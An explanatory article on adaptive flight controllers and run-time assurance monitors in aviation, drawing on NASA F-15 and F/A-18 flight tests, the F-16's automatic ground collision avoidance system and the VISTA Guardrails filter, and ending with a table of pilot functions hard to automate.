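In 2006, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with three neural networks that kept learning in flight, one each for roll, pitch and yaw. The networks adjusted a fixed controller's commands whenever the aircraft strayed from its reference model. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, describes the flights, whose goal was to improve the handling of a damaged aircraft by one full level.

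The levels come from the Cooper-Harper scale, on which a test pilot scores how easily an aircraft can perform a set task. Ratings of 1 to 3 are Level 1, meaning satisfactory, 4 to 6 are Level 2, and 7 to 9 are Level 3. The pilots also used a scale for pilot-induced oscillation (PIO), which runs from 1, for no unwanted motion, to 6. A 4 means that oscillations develop, and a 5 means that they grow.

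Two pilots flew in formation and tracked a turning target while their aircraft simulated two kinds of damage. The first kind made the aircraft less stable by altering the signal to its canards, small surfaces ahead of the wing. Its effect was milder than predicted in the simulator. In formation, Pilot A's PIO rating improved from 4 to 1 when the networks were on. Pilot B found some improvement in pitch, but his ratings for sideways control got worse when he tracked the target.

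The second kind of damage froze the left stabilator, one of the two tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll, so pulling the nose up also rolled the aircraft. The networks reduced this coupling somewhat but made the aircraft much more prone to PIO in pitch. When Pilot B tracked the target with the stabilator frozen at its normal position, his PIO rating for pitch worsened from 2 to 5. In formation flight with the same failure, his rating for precise sideways control worsened to 7, which is Level 3.

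Some of these results depended on when the pilot gave the rating. Pilot A noticed that formation flying improved markedly after the first 30 seconds, and the recorded network weights had changed at about the same time. Pilot B said his rating was changing during the task.

Bomben and colleagues also found that, without the networks, the pilots coped with the coupling better than expected but had more trouble with tasks that needed sideways movement. They suggested that preventing PIO might matter more for a safe recovery than removing the coupling. The networks had reduced the coupling, which the pilots could partly handle themselves, but had also introduced PIO, which the pilots handled badly.

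The system also needed extensive tuning in the simulator. Bomben and colleagues admit that this contradicts the promise that it would cope with unforeseen failures.

#### How NASA kept the F-15 tests safe

The pilots needed as many as 14 switch and button presses to engage the full system. The control room cleared each selection beforehand and then confirmed that the crew had made the right one. The pilots had three ways to switch the system off.

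Engineers also restricted what the networks could command by setting a moving window around the current command. The networks could make small changes quickly within the window, and because the window could drift slowly, they could also make large corrections gradually. The research system disengaged if a command stayed at the edge of the window for too long, or immediately if the command crossed a fixed outer boundary. Normal flying caused no false alarms, but aggressive flying sometimes tripped the limiter.

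The aircraft's structure needed protection too, because the networks could use the control surfaces in unusual combinations. The flight computer had too little memory to run the model that predicted structural loads, so engineers used the model to plan the flights and ran it in the control room. They chose only manoeuvres with predicted loads of at most 70% of the design limit. Loads on the ailerons still reached 84% a few times.

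### Three designs on an F/A-18

NASA's next programme tried something simpler, in the hope that regulators could approve it more easily. It used MRAC, with a law like the one in the first section, on an F/A-18 fighter. Engineers built three versions:

- The simple design had one effective adaptive gain in pitch and one in roll.
- The normalised design slowed the learning during rapid motion and added a term to damp swings in the gain. Engineers added these because the simple design had sometimes over-adapted in the simulator until the control surfaces reached their speed limits and the aircraft became unstable.
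- The full design added another adaptive number in each axis, which could cancel disturbances that did not come from the aircraft's own pitching or rolling.

All three sat on top of a fixed controller that used a model of the aircraft to work out how far to move each surface. To simulate a loss of damping, the aircraft's natural resistance to pitching or rolling, the engineers put false values into that model. They cut damping by 80% in pitch in one failure and by 117% in roll in another, which made the aircraft weakly amplify a roll instead of resisting it.

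The tasks had two parts. The pilot first moved quickly to a position or target (acquisition) and then held the aim steady (fine tracking).

| Simulated failure | Pilots | Effect of adaptation on the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 80% less pitch damping | 2 | Better acquisition with all three designs, little or no gain in fine tracking |
| 117% less roll damping | 2 | Better acquisition with all three; the full design restored Level 1 in fine tracking |
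| Roll stick also commands pitch | 3 | Best with the full design |
| Left stabilator frozen | 2 | No clear trend |

The full design did best against the coupling failure, in which moving the stick sideways also pitched the aircraft. Schaefer and colleagues summarise the result as an improvement from Level 2 to Level 1. In fine tracking, all three pilots rated the failed aircraft with the full design the same as the healthy aircraft without adaptation. But in acquisition, some ratings with adaptation reached Level 1 and others stayed in Level 2.

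The recordings show that the extra adaptive number helped because it let the full design cancel unwanted pitching separately. The simpler designs could reduce it only by making the aircraft respond less to every pitch command. As soon as the pilot wanted to pitch, the weaker response became an error and the gain moved back. The pilots had less to do with the full design. One pilot, when flying with the fixed controller, moved the stick forward or back whenever he moved it sideways, to cancel the coupling. He needed only about half as much of this correction with the full design.

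#### Harm to a healthy aircraft

An adaptive controller is used mostly on undamaged aircraft, so NASA required it to "do no harm" there. Only Pilot A tested all three designs on the healthy F/A-18 in the target-tracking task. He rated the simple and normalised designs Level 1. He gave the full design a Cooper-Harper rating of 5 in acquisition and a PIO rating of 3, because the nose kept overshooting the target.

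The disturbance number in pitch had been swinging, although the aircraft had met no turbulence. It changed with the pilot's own commands, and this altered how strongly the aircraft responded to them. Pilot A found the response unpredictable, his inputs became too aggressive, and he had to ease off to let the motion die away.

That number doesn't justify rejecting the full design, because the engineers had deliberately left out its damping term for that test to find out whether slowing the learning was enough by itself. Later simulations suggested that restoring the term would help. Still, the design with the best results on a damaged aircraft was also the only one that made a healthy aircraft worse, and nearly all airline flights are in healthy aircraft.

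#### How the wake misled the gain

The most serious event happened with the normalised design and reduced roll damping. Pilot A was flying close behind another aircraft, and the swirling air from its wingtip applied a steady rolling force to his aircraft in one direction. The adaptive gain was at the right value to cancel the failure, but within a few seconds it had moved to a value that roughly doubled the failure's effect, and a severe PIO in roll began.

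The adaptation law from the first section shows how this can happen:

k′ = γ(p − pₘ)p

To stay level in the wake, the pilot has to hold the stick to one side. The reference model contains no wake, so it predicts that the aircraft will roll in response to the stick. The aircraft stays level, which leaves a steady error. If p − pₘ = −b, with b constant, then

k′ = −γbp

p is the rate of change of bank angle, so k changes by −γb for every degree of bank. The gain now follows the bank angle and no longer reflects the damping.

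In the first section's example, the right gain was 2 for the healthy aircraft and 3 for the damaged one. With γ = 0.02 and b = 5, a roll of 10 degrees in the wrong direction moves k from 3 to 2, which removes the whole correction. Another 10 degrees moves k to 1, leaving the aircraft with no roll damping. In the F/A-18 recordings, one roll likewise removed the correction, and about two seconds later another produced a correction of the same size in the wrong direction.

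With the simple law, rolling back again would restore the gain. The normalised design also divides the learning rate by a quantity such as 1 + 0.1p², where p is the roll rate in degrees per second. Each degree of bank then changes the gain ten times as much when the aircraft rolls at 1 degree per second as when it rolls at 10. A slow roll one way and a quick roll back no longer cancel, so the gain can keep moving in one direction over repeated rolls. Engineers had added normalisation to prevent over-adaptation, but it may have contributed to this failure.

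#### One pilot's rudder

The same thing happened more mildly without any wake. During target tracking with reduced pitch damping, Pilot A habitually held some rudder and balanced it with opposite stick, while Pilot B kept his feet off the pedals. Pilot A's steady stick input produced a steady roll error, so his roll gains were generally larger and less settled than Pilot B's.

The aircraft had no fault in roll during this test, so the controller had nothing to correct there. But with the normalised design, Pilot A's technique caused the controller to adapt in a way that made the roll less stable, and he complained that the nose traced a figure of eight. Hanson and colleagues proposed filtering steady signals out of the roll adaptation, as they had already done in pitch.

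A certification test with only Pilot B would probably have missed this. He flew more aggressively than Pilot A and set off more of the full design's swings in pitch, so his way of flying was not safer in general.

#### Small errors and poor ratings

The proof in the first section guarantees that the error between the aircraft and its reference model shrinks, but the F/A-18 pilots often did not give better ratings when that error was smaller.

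With reduced pitch damping, the normalised design brought Pilot A's pitch error in fine tracking back to about the level of the healthy aircraft. He still rated this combination a 5, largely because of the figure of eight, compared with a 2 for the healthy aircraft with the fixed controller. With the stabilator frozen, the full design reduced both pitch and roll errors, but its ratings hardly differed from those of the fixed controller.

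The error also depends on how the pilot flies, and a low error can partly reflect distrust of the controller. In acquisition with reduced roll damping, Pilot A had his lowest error with the normalised design, which he rated worst of the three. He flew more gently with it, and his largest roll commands with the other two designs were 20% to 50% bigger. This was his second attempt at the task, after the severe PIO, and Hanson and colleagues suggest that the experience may have made him more cautious.

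#### Safe height, safe speed and a way out

The engineers confined these evaluations to about 240 knots and 25,000 feet. At that speed, no unexpected combination of control surface movements could overload the structure, and the altitude left room to recover. The rules did not allow landings with the experimental software, so the pilots flew in formation instead. In earlier research, formation flying had given results similar to those of some landing tasks.

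In the formation tests, the pilot selected a failure, started it with a button on the stick and pressed the button again to switch on the adaptation. According to Miller in *Nonlinear Dynamic Inversion Baseline Control Law*, the pilot could press the autopilot disconnect switch at any time to return the aircraft to its ordinary flight software. The research computer also limited the heights and speeds at which the experiment could stay engaged.

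When a pilot disengaged the experiment, the adaptation and the simulated failure both ended, leaving a healthy F/A-18. A pilot who switched off an adaptive controller after real damage would still have to fly a damaged aircraft. Being able to disengage made these tests acceptable, but it would help much less in the emergencies the controllers are meant for.

### Steering a rocket by hand

The autopilot of NASA's Space Launch System, a large rocket for carrying astronauts, includes an adaptive part. In 2013 NASA was considering letting the crew steer by hand for part of the ascent. Engineers tested manual steering with the adaptive autopilot by making an F/A-18 move in pitch like the rocket, as Hanson, Miller and colleagues report in *Launch Vehicle Manual Steering with Adaptive Augmenting Control*. Two pilots flew 25 runs of about 70 seconds each.

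This controller has only one adaptive number, which multiplies the autopilot's commands and must stay between 0.5 and 2. The number rises when the rocket fails to follow the commands and falls when the commands oscillate rapidly, which the designers took as a sign that the rocket was bending or its fuel was sloshing. Otherwise it drifts back to 1.

Such a system responds to a pilot's quick corrections much as it does to sloshing fuel. When the pilots steered hard, the multiplier fell and the vehicle responded less, so they steered harder and the multiplier fell again. In three of the four comparisons on a healthy rocket, adaptation raised the measured workload, and the PIO ratings were the same or worse.

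One simulated emergency combined strong winds with two steering failures. On his first attempt with adaptation, one pilot tried to correct his errors tightly. The multiplier swung between 0.5 and 2, and he gave a PIO rating of 5. On his next attempt, he deliberately flew more gently. The multiplier stayed away from its limits, his errors fell to about what they had been without adaptation, and he gave a rating of 4.

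Every value in those swings was within the approved range, but a range that suits the autopilot may not suit a pilot. In the earlier crossover example, doubling the aircraft's response made the loop with a pilot unstable. Limiting an adaptive value's range also doesn't limit how often it changes or prevent it from changing in step with the pilot.

Adaptation did help in some emergencies. In one test, a pilot steering without it set the fuel sloshing until the simulated rocket exceeded its load limit after about 48 seconds. With adaptation, he completed the run. Pilots also helped in the emergency with strong winds, where manual steering kept the loads within limits but the autopilot without adaptation lost the rocket.

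But manual steering never outperformed the autopilot with adaptation. Hanson and colleagues recommended against combining the adaptive part with manual steering unless designers changed one or the other, for example by filtering the pilot's commands. Gentle flying reduced the problem, but the researchers expected crews to steer by hand only after something had failed, when people naturally make stronger corrections.

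### What a handful of pilots can establish

A single severe PIO proves that one can happen. The F/A-18 case is especially convincing because the recordings show how the wake, the error and the gain were connected, second by second, and the adaptation law predicts the same sequence, so repeating it with ten other pilots would add little credibility.

These tests are much less useful for estimating how common such events are. As with the small simulator experiments, even 25 runs without a PIO could not rule out a rate of 11% per run. A good estimate would also need runs that resemble normal service, and these concentrated on one or two flight conditions.

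The average ratings need even more caution. Schaefer and colleagues used Cooper-Harper ratings for fine tracking with two failures to estimate that adaptation improved performance by roughly 50%. The scale ranks aircraft, but nobody has established that the step from 2 to 3 equals the step from 5 to 6, so a percentage means little. The same pilot can also give very different ratings to the same aircraft. With the F-15's stabilator frozen at its normal position and the networks off, Pilot A gave 6 and 5 for the two parts of the formation task on one flight, and 3 for both on another. That difference is larger than most of the improvements attributed to adaptation.

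Practice may explain some of it, because the F-15 pilots flew each failure first without the networks and then with them, so they knew the failure better by the adaptive runs. Bomben and colleagues noticed how much their pilots had adapted, and proposed bringing in guest pilots to fly the worst failures for the first time. The F/A-18 pilots turned on the adaptation themselves, so they knew when to expect a difference. All of these pilots were test pilots waiting for a failure they had just selected, so the tests did not include surprise failures.

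### Later piloted flights

More recent designs try to allow fast learning without violent control movements. In L1 adaptive control, which Hovakimyan of the University of Illinois helped to develop, the controller estimates changes in the aircraft quickly but filters its corrections before they reach the control surfaces. Designers can then choose the speed of learning and the robustness of the control loop largely separately. This addresses the high-frequency oscillations that occur in fast MRAC designs. Filtering alone would not enable a controller to determine whether a slow, steady error came from damage, a wake or the pilot's rudder input.

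The Illinois group's flights used a Learjet that can imitate the handling of other aircraft, with a safety pilot beside the pilot testing the controller. Konatala and colleagues later flew their self-learning controller on a Cessna Citation, and the US Air Force has flown learned controllers on a modified F-16 with pilots aboard to take over. As on the NASA flights, someone in the cockpit could switch back to a controller that did not learn.

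## How can software do the limiting?

A pilot can restrain an autopilot without knowing its internal settings. If the aircraft is getting too low, the pilot needs to know the height, the rate of descent and how much room a pull-up takes. Run-time assurance does the same thing in software, using a monitor to supervise a complex controller.

This might avoid the testing problem from the first section, because engineers may be able to verify a simple monitor that checks only the aircraft and ignores the controller's gains. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe this as a near-term path to certifying autonomous controllers. Their tutorial, based largely on the US Air Force Research Laboratory's experience, treats the supervised controller as a black box, which can be a neural network, an adaptive controller or a human pilot.

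### Switching to a backup

In the simplest design, which engineers call the Simplex architecture, a main controller does the flying and a backup controller stands ready with a simpler manoeuvre, such as levelling the wings and pulling up. Many times a second, the software goes through these steps:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the aircraft's state a moment later if it obeys that command.
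3. The monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the aircraft safe from that state.
4. If it could, the switch passes the command to the control surfaces. Otherwise, it connects the backup.

The third step is easy to get wrong. Suppose the aircraft must stay above a minimum height, called the floor, and the backup can pull up at 5 metres per second squared, which would feel like about 1.5 g. Stopping a descent of w metres per second then takes w²/10 metres of height, so a descent of 60 metres per second takes 360 metres to stop.

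A monitor that simulates the main controller a few seconds ahead, and switches to the backup only if the main controller would break the limit, can switch too late. With a three-second look-ahead and a steady descent of 60 metres per second, it switches 180 metres above the floor. The backup needs 360 metres to stop the descent, so the aircraft is still descending at about 42 metres per second when it passes through the floor.

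*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) uses a small counterexample to show that such rules cannot guarantee safety, and that looking further ahead does not always solve the problem. The monitor has to switch to the backup while the aircraft is still in the recoverable set, the states from which the backup can keep it safe indefinitely. In this example, the monitor must switch before the height above the floor falls below w²/10, with some margin for delay. If the backup takes half a second to act, an aircraft descending at 60 metres per second loses another 30 metres.

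The right switching rule provably keeps an aircraft safe if it starts in the recoverable set. The switch accepts a command only if it leads to another recoverable state. If the switch rejects the command, the backup flies and, by definition, keeps the aircraft in the set. The aircraft therefore never leaves the set, whatever the main controller commands, so the proof holds for any gain in an adaptive controller.

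The difficulty is finding the recoverable set. Here it has a simple formula, but a real aircraft has far more variables. One solution is to simulate the backup during flight, starting from the current state, and check that the whole escape path is safe. The path has to end somewhere the aircraft can stay. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so designers may end the path in a circle that it can keep flying. Hobbs and colleagues warn that prediction errors grow with the length of the path.

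Designers also have to decide when the main controller gets control back. If it takes over again as soon as the aircraft is in a safe state, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, which wears out actuators and makes the ride unpleasant. Designers can instead leave the backup in control until the aircraft meets a separate condition, such as being clear of the ground.

### Changing a command as little as possible

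A filter can act earlier and more gently than a switch, which does nothing until the last moment and then takes over completely. The filter changes the main controller's command only as far as a safety condition requires.

One such condition uses a control barrier function. Let H be the height above the floor and H′ its rate of change. The filter requires

H′ ≥ −0.1H

so the descent rate may not exceed 0.1 per second times the height. At 600 metres the aircraft may descend at 60 metres per second, and at 100 metres it may descend at only 10. If it always descends as fast as the condition allows, it takes about 18 seconds to go from 600 metres to 100 and another 23 to reach 10. It never reaches the floor.

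In the general form, engineers choose a function h that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and require h′ ≥ −α(h). The function α is zero when h is zero and increases with h. At the edge, h therefore cannot decrease, so the aircraft cannot cross it. Among the commands that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the main controller's command. If a pilot asks for a descent of 40 metres per second, the filter allows it at 600 metres but limits it to 30 metres per second at 300 metres.

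This table compares the condition with the fastest descent from which the backup in the earlier example could still recover.

| Height above the floor | Descent rate allowed by the barrier condition | Fastest recoverable descent rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 2.5 m/s | 16 m/s |
| 100 m | 10 m/s | 32 m/s |
| 600 m | 60 m/s | 77 m/s |
| 1,200 m | 120 m/s | 110 m/s |

Near the floor, the filter is stricter than it needs to be because it intervenes gently. At 1,200 metres, however, it allows a descent that the aircraft can no longer stop in time. The simple condition assumes that the filter can set the descent rate directly, but a real aircraft has limited acceleration and can't change its descent rate instantly.

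This also causes a more basic problem. The condition H′ ≥ −0.1H does not contain the acceleration. When the aircraft reaches the permitted descent rate, no choice of acceleration can change that rate instantly, so the filter has nothing to adjust.

Engineers solve this by adding a second condition that limits how fast the aircraft may use up its margin. Let d be the descent rate, a the upward acceleration and m = 0.1H − d the margin that remains. The margin changes at a rate of a − 0.1d. If it may not shrink faster than 0.5 per second times its own size, then

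a ≥ 0.1d − 0.5m

which does contain the acceleration. With a steady descent of 40 metres per second, the filter now leaves the pilot alone down to 480 metres. Then it requires a pull-up that grows to about 2.7 metres per second squared over four seconds and fades as the descent slows. The switch would have waited until 160 metres and pulled at the full 5.

The acceleration limit can still leave the filter with no acceptable command. With no margin left, the new condition requires a = 0.1d, which is 6 metres per second squared at a descent rate of 60 metres per second, but the aircraft can manage only 5. In this example, engineers could solve the problem by also capping the descent rate at 50 metres per second. For a full model of an aircraft, Hobbs and colleagues think the main challenge of this kind of filter is finding a large region in which an acceptable command always exists.

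### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The best-known run-time assurance system in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, supervises a human pilot. The US Air Force began fitting it to its F-16 fighters in the autumn of 2014. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery started now, and compares that path with a digital terrain map plus a safety buffer. When the path meets the buffer, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

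Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness over Arizona in May 2016, during a turn of nearly 9 g. His F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor called to him over the radio. The system recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The designers worked hard to avoid needless interventions. Their requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. Not interfering ranked above preventing collisions because pilots could turn the system off, and one told researchers that pilots would probably do so after a single false pull-up.

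To find out when an intervention would be needless, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground at various angles and speeds, and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The results led to a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last moment when pulling up would still avoid a crash. An alert pilot would have pulled up before then, so a later intervention by the system is not a nuisance. In a dive that loses 200 metres per second, the aircraft drops 300 metres in that time.

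The system also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speed, at a very high angle of attack, and when equipment it depends on has failed. Pilots can interrupt a recovery or choose a setting with smaller buffers for low flying.

By the latest count, the system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, gave these figures when it announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system (JNS, *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*). Hobbs and Li (2023) had already reported the same totals in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*. These rescues are easier to count than those by airline pilots because the system records every activation. However, someone still has to judge whether the pilot would have recovered without it, and the total leaves out false activations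 and crashes that the system failed to prevent.

Other air forces evidently find the record convincing. Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026) reports that Taiwan plans to equip all its F-16Vs with the system before the end of 2028, after losing one off its east coast in January 2026. The air force said a computer failure could have caused that crash, in which case the system might not have helped, since it also needs working computers. The US Navy will install it on its F/A-18E/Fs and EA-18s, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

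This is strong evidence that software can hold an aircraft to one clear limit better than an unconscious or disoriented pilot can, but weaker evidence that it can restrain adaptive automation. An F-16 almost always has a capable pilot, so the system rarely has to act, whereas a controller that adapts badly might keep reaching its limits for an entire flight.

### A filter on the VISTA F-16

Engineers tested software limits under that kind of sustained pressure on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for research. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report 14 test points over five flights in September 2024. They believe these were the first tests of a control barrier method on a full-scale aeroplane. Artificial intelligence can fly VISTA, but in these tests a human pilot acted as the unsafe controller and tried to break the limits.

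The filter, called Guardrails, enforced a load between 0.2 and 4 g, an altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and a geofence, which is a line on the map that the aircraft may not cross. Its backup maneuver was a level 180-degree turn. The software kept simulating that turn from the aircraft's current state and measured how close the aircraft would come to breaking a limit.

Guardrails does not search for the smallest safe change, as the filter described above does. It mixes the two commands:

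final command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

The number λ is close to 0 far from the limits and rises to 1 at the edge of the recoverable set. If λ is 0.5, the pilot pushes for 0 g and the backup asks for 2 g, the aircraft gets 1 g. This needs much less computation than solving for the closest safe command, so it suits a model with many variables. (For the load limits, the software simply refused to pass on any command outside the range.)

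The aircraft stayed within the height limits and the geofence in every test, even when the pilot tried to break several limits at once. In one test, the pilot tried to bank towards the geofence for about half a minute while the filter held the aircraft parallel to it. When the pilot turned away, the filter returned control. The measured load exceeded its limits by fractions of a g because the real aircraft's response was more complicated than the model's.

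The flight was less smooth at the height limits, where the aircraft bounced gently up and down when the pilot kept pushing against them. Singletary and colleagues attribute this to rapid changes in λ as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. The filter, rather like the adaptive controllers on NASA's F/A-18, changed how strongly the aircraft responded to the pilot in step with the aircraft's own motion. Giving the backup more authority would reduce the bouncing, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control. They also found that the filter became active rather far from the floor.

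All 14 tests met the team's criteria for success, but 14 tests are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 19%. Singletary also heads 3Laws, which sells this kind of safety software. The recordings are still good evidence that the method works on a real aircraft at a safe altitude.

### Neural networks on either side of the monitor

A monitor that does not depend on how the main controller works internally should suit neural networks particularly well. According to Miller and colleagues, engineers have already used run-time assurance for tasks including taxiing with learned components and air-collision avoidance. For a taxiing network, the obvious property to monitor is the aircraft's position on the runway, and braking to a stop is an unusually good backup.

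In their own simulations, Miller and colleagues used a neural network as the monitor, which chose between an aggressive controller and a more cautious one. A vehicle or aircraft had to follow a leader closely without hitting it or, in some versions, nearby obstacles. Monitors that predicted the aggressive controller's path sometimes switched too late, as in the height example. The network learned by trial and error, with a reward for each moment it safely left the aggressive controller in control and a large penalty for a violation. It had no violations in the scenarios tested, including some with starting positions it had not trained on. It often kept the aggressive controller in control more than 50% longer than the other monitors did.

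Miller and colleagues prove that with a large enough penalty, the best possible switching rule is also safe, if a safe rule exists. But training does not necessarily find the best rule, and it evidently did not in two scenarios where another monitor used the aggressive controller more. The trained networks also had between about half a million and two million parameters. If engineers can't verify a neural network that flies the aircraft, supervising it with another neural network doesn't help much.

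Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by restricting the monitor to a simple formula that engineers can read and check. The monitor multiplied a few measurements, such as the velocity, the wind and the direction and distance to the edge of the permitted area, by learned weights and added up the results. In experiments with a simulated six-rotor drone that had a parachute as its backup, the formula consistently outperformed a hand-designed rule.

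A false alarm also ends the flight, because the drone cannot resume flying after the parachute opens. Lazarus and colleagues set a penalty of 1 for leaving the permitted area and a smaller penalty, α, for opening the parachute. If waiting is not an option, opening the parachute is worthwhile when the chance of leaving exceeds α. If α is 0.1, the threshold is a 10% chance, and up to nine out of ten openings at that threshold would be unnecessary. A higher α would save more flights but allow more escapes. Somebody has to choose α based on what lies beyond the boundary.

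### The standard ASTM F3269

The standards body ASTM International issued F3269 in 2017 and revised it in 2021. It describes methods for keeping the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft with complex functions within safe bounds. Hobbs and Li call the two versions the first certification recommendations for run-time assurance.

The standard's architecture places monitors and a switch around the complex function, and the switch can select from one or more recovery functions. An aircraft might have separate recovery functions for avoiding terrain, other aircraft and no-fly zones. Supporters of this approach want to focus heavy verification on the monitors, switch and recovery functions, which are simple enough for it, instead of on the complex function. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the revised version also allows for filters that modify commands instead of switching.

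F3269 gives manufacturers and regulators a shared design to discuss. But it covers unmanned aircraft, and following it does not show that a particular monitor has the right limits or that its backup works, so it is not a basis for carrying passengers without a pilot.

### Limits that nobody specified

A monitor enforces only the properties that someone has written into it. During some of the VISTA flights, the aircraft lost speed rapidly while the filter was enforcing its limits on height, load and position. A pilot would pay attention to airspeed without being told to, but the filter had no limits on angle of attack or pitch, which Singletary and colleagues suggest adding.

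The usual reply is that engineers can add the missing property, and the F-16's ground avoidance system shows how much is possible. Its long list of exceptions reflects decades of research into what pilots do near the ground. But the system only prevents crashes into the ground, and human pilots handle everything else. To replace those pilots, engineers would have to write down every other limit that pilots now apply, including some they may apply without thinking.

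If an adaptive controller's gain drifted to a bad value during a quiet cruise, a monitor of height, speed and attitude would not detect the drift, so it would have to intervene after the next gust or sharp turn. Engineers could also limit the gains, or how fast the commands may change, as NASA did on the F-15, but such limits may be wrong after unforeseen damage.

Pilots also deal with limits that have become wrong, as the crew of Qantas Flight 72 did. A second monitor could supervise the first, but engineers would have to get its limits right as well.

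### Bad sensors and false alarms

A monitor can process its inputs correctly and still give a wrong result if a sensor reading is false. Designers therefore use several sensors and compare them, which works well when faults are independent. Suppose each of three sensors gives a false reading in one hour out of 10,000. Two of them will be wrong in the same hour about three times in 100 million hours. But if one fault in a hundred has a cause that affects all three, such as ice, shared failures will occur about once in a million hours, over thirty times as often. Adding a fourth sensor of the same type would barely reduce that rate.

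Artificial intelligence can fail abruptly and in unfamiliar ways, so Hobbs and Li similarly suggest that redundancy may not be the best remedy. Three copies of one neural network would make the same mistake on the same image.

Designers can also have the software check for impossible values and missing signals. The F-16 system does this because a failure of the inertial navigation could otherwise cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. When it detects such a failure, it does not intervene, and the pilot has to manage without its protection. That is sensible with a pilot on board, but an aircraft without one would need something else that could take over with the same instruments missing.

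False alarms matter more when real emergencies are rare. If an airliner needed a monitor's intervention once in a million flight hours, and the monitor intervened wrongly once in 100,000, ten out of every eleven interventions would be mistakes. The monitor might still save lives overall if the mistakes were harmless, but a sudden pull-up in an airliner can throw people about the cabin. If the monitor waited longer before intervening, it would make fewer mistakes but catch more emergencies too late.

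Filters make this less severe, because a small error produces a small change in the command, but they do not remove the problem. If a faulty sensor reports that the aircraft is at its minimum altitude when it is well above it, a filter will prevent the aircraft from descending, and it may never be able to land.

### When the backup is not safe

The proof of safety assumes that the aircraft starts in a state from which the backup can recover. The set of such states depends on what the aircraft can do, and damage can shrink it suddenly. In the height example, the monitor allows a descent of 60 metres per second until 360 metres above the floor. If damage has reduced the maximum pull-up from 5 metres per second squared to 2, stopping that descent takes 900 metres. The monitor still switches to the backup at 360 metres, so the aircraft passes through the floor at about 46 metres per second.

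A simple backup may also be worse than the controller it replaces. If damage in the first section's roll example were severe enough that θ = 3.5, an adaptive controller with enough freedom might stabilise the aircraft. A fixed backup with a gain of 2 would give p′ = 1.5p, so a roll rate of 1 degree per second would grow to about 20 degrees per second within two seconds. In this case, the monitor should leave the adaptive controller in control, even though nobody could verify it.

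Miller and colleagues illustrate the general form of this problem with a system that is safe as long as the main controller keeps flying it, but that passes through a state from which the backup would fail. A monitor that follows the recoverable-set rule never lets the main controller enter that state, so it uses the backup the whole time. In their example, this only wastes the main controller's abilities. But if a damaged aircraft is already outside the backup's recoverable set, the rule offers no safe choice.

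Defenders of run-time assurance have two good replies. The first is to provide several backups. A larger choice of manoeuvres enlarges the recoverable set, and the F-16's separate system for avoiding other aircraft already considers nine manoeuvres. But the backups can conflict. Hobbs and colleagues discuss an architecture that deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, so it might cross a geofence to avoid hitting the ground. That is clearly the right choice in most cases, but someone has to rank the dangers in advance. A single system that considers all the dangers together can find better solutions, but it costs much more and takes much longer to develop.

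The other reply is that the backup can be complex, as long as a simple monitor checks each escape path it proposes. If the backup fails to find a new safe path, the aircraft follows the last one that passed the check. In principle, the adaptive controller could then help with the escape. But the check relies on a model of what the aircraft can do, and just after serious damage nobody has a reliable one. Engineers can allow for some uncertainty by checking a range of possible paths. The wider the range, the sooner the monitor has to intervene, and with enough uncertainty no path will pass.

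Even a working backup may keep an aeroplane safe only for a while. The aeroplane can circle safely until its fuel runs low, but then something has to choose a runway and land, which is what emergency autoland systems do. If a crew is on board, a monitor can level the aircraft and leave the rest to them.

Current designs generally keep that possibility. Hobbs and colleagues include a human supervisor among the monitors in a run-time assurance system, who can switch the system off, change its sensitivity or start a recovery by hand. D'Urso (2026), in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*, reports that the US Air Force and the defence research agency DARPA kept people "on the loop" when they flew F-16s modified for artificial intelligence in 2026. This means that the software acts without asking for approval each time, while a person supervises it.

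## Which pilot functions are hardest to give to a machine?

A monitor can keep an aircraft above a minimum height without information about why it is descending. A pilot also has to find out why, because ice on the wings calls for a different response from a faulty altimeter. The pilot may then have to choose another airport, agree on the change with a controller, and decide whether the usual procedure still makes sense.

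Alves and colleagues tried to list what a machine would need in order to do this work in place of one of an airliner's two pilots. One pilot flies while the other watches the instruments and talks on the radio, and they can swap. The team interviewed an experienced corporate-jet pilot. For each task in cruise, approach and an emergency landing, they recorded what triggers it, what information it needs and what it produces.

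They listed more than 150 requirements. Many are simple, such as converting units or reading a checklist aloud. But the list also requires the machine to know when to expect a deviation from standard procedure and to know emergency procedures that are not in the checklist, and no product could be tested against either requirement as written.

| Function | Must sense | Must know | Must decide | Demonstrated so far |
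|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a fault | System readings, noise, smell, vibration | How each system fails and what else the failure affects | Which cause fits all the signs | Warnings and checklists for listed faults |
| Choosing which instrument to believe | The same quantity from independent sources | Which sensors share a weakness | Which reading to ignore, and for how long | Voting between sensors, rejection of impossible values |
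| Weighing weather and diversion | Wind, rain, fuel, runway condition | What the aircraft can still do | Where to land, and how soon | Automatic choice of airport and landing in small aircraft |
| Talking with controllers | Speech on a busy radio channel | Call signs, standard phrases, earlier agreements | What to accept, question or refuse | Automatic emergency broadcasts |
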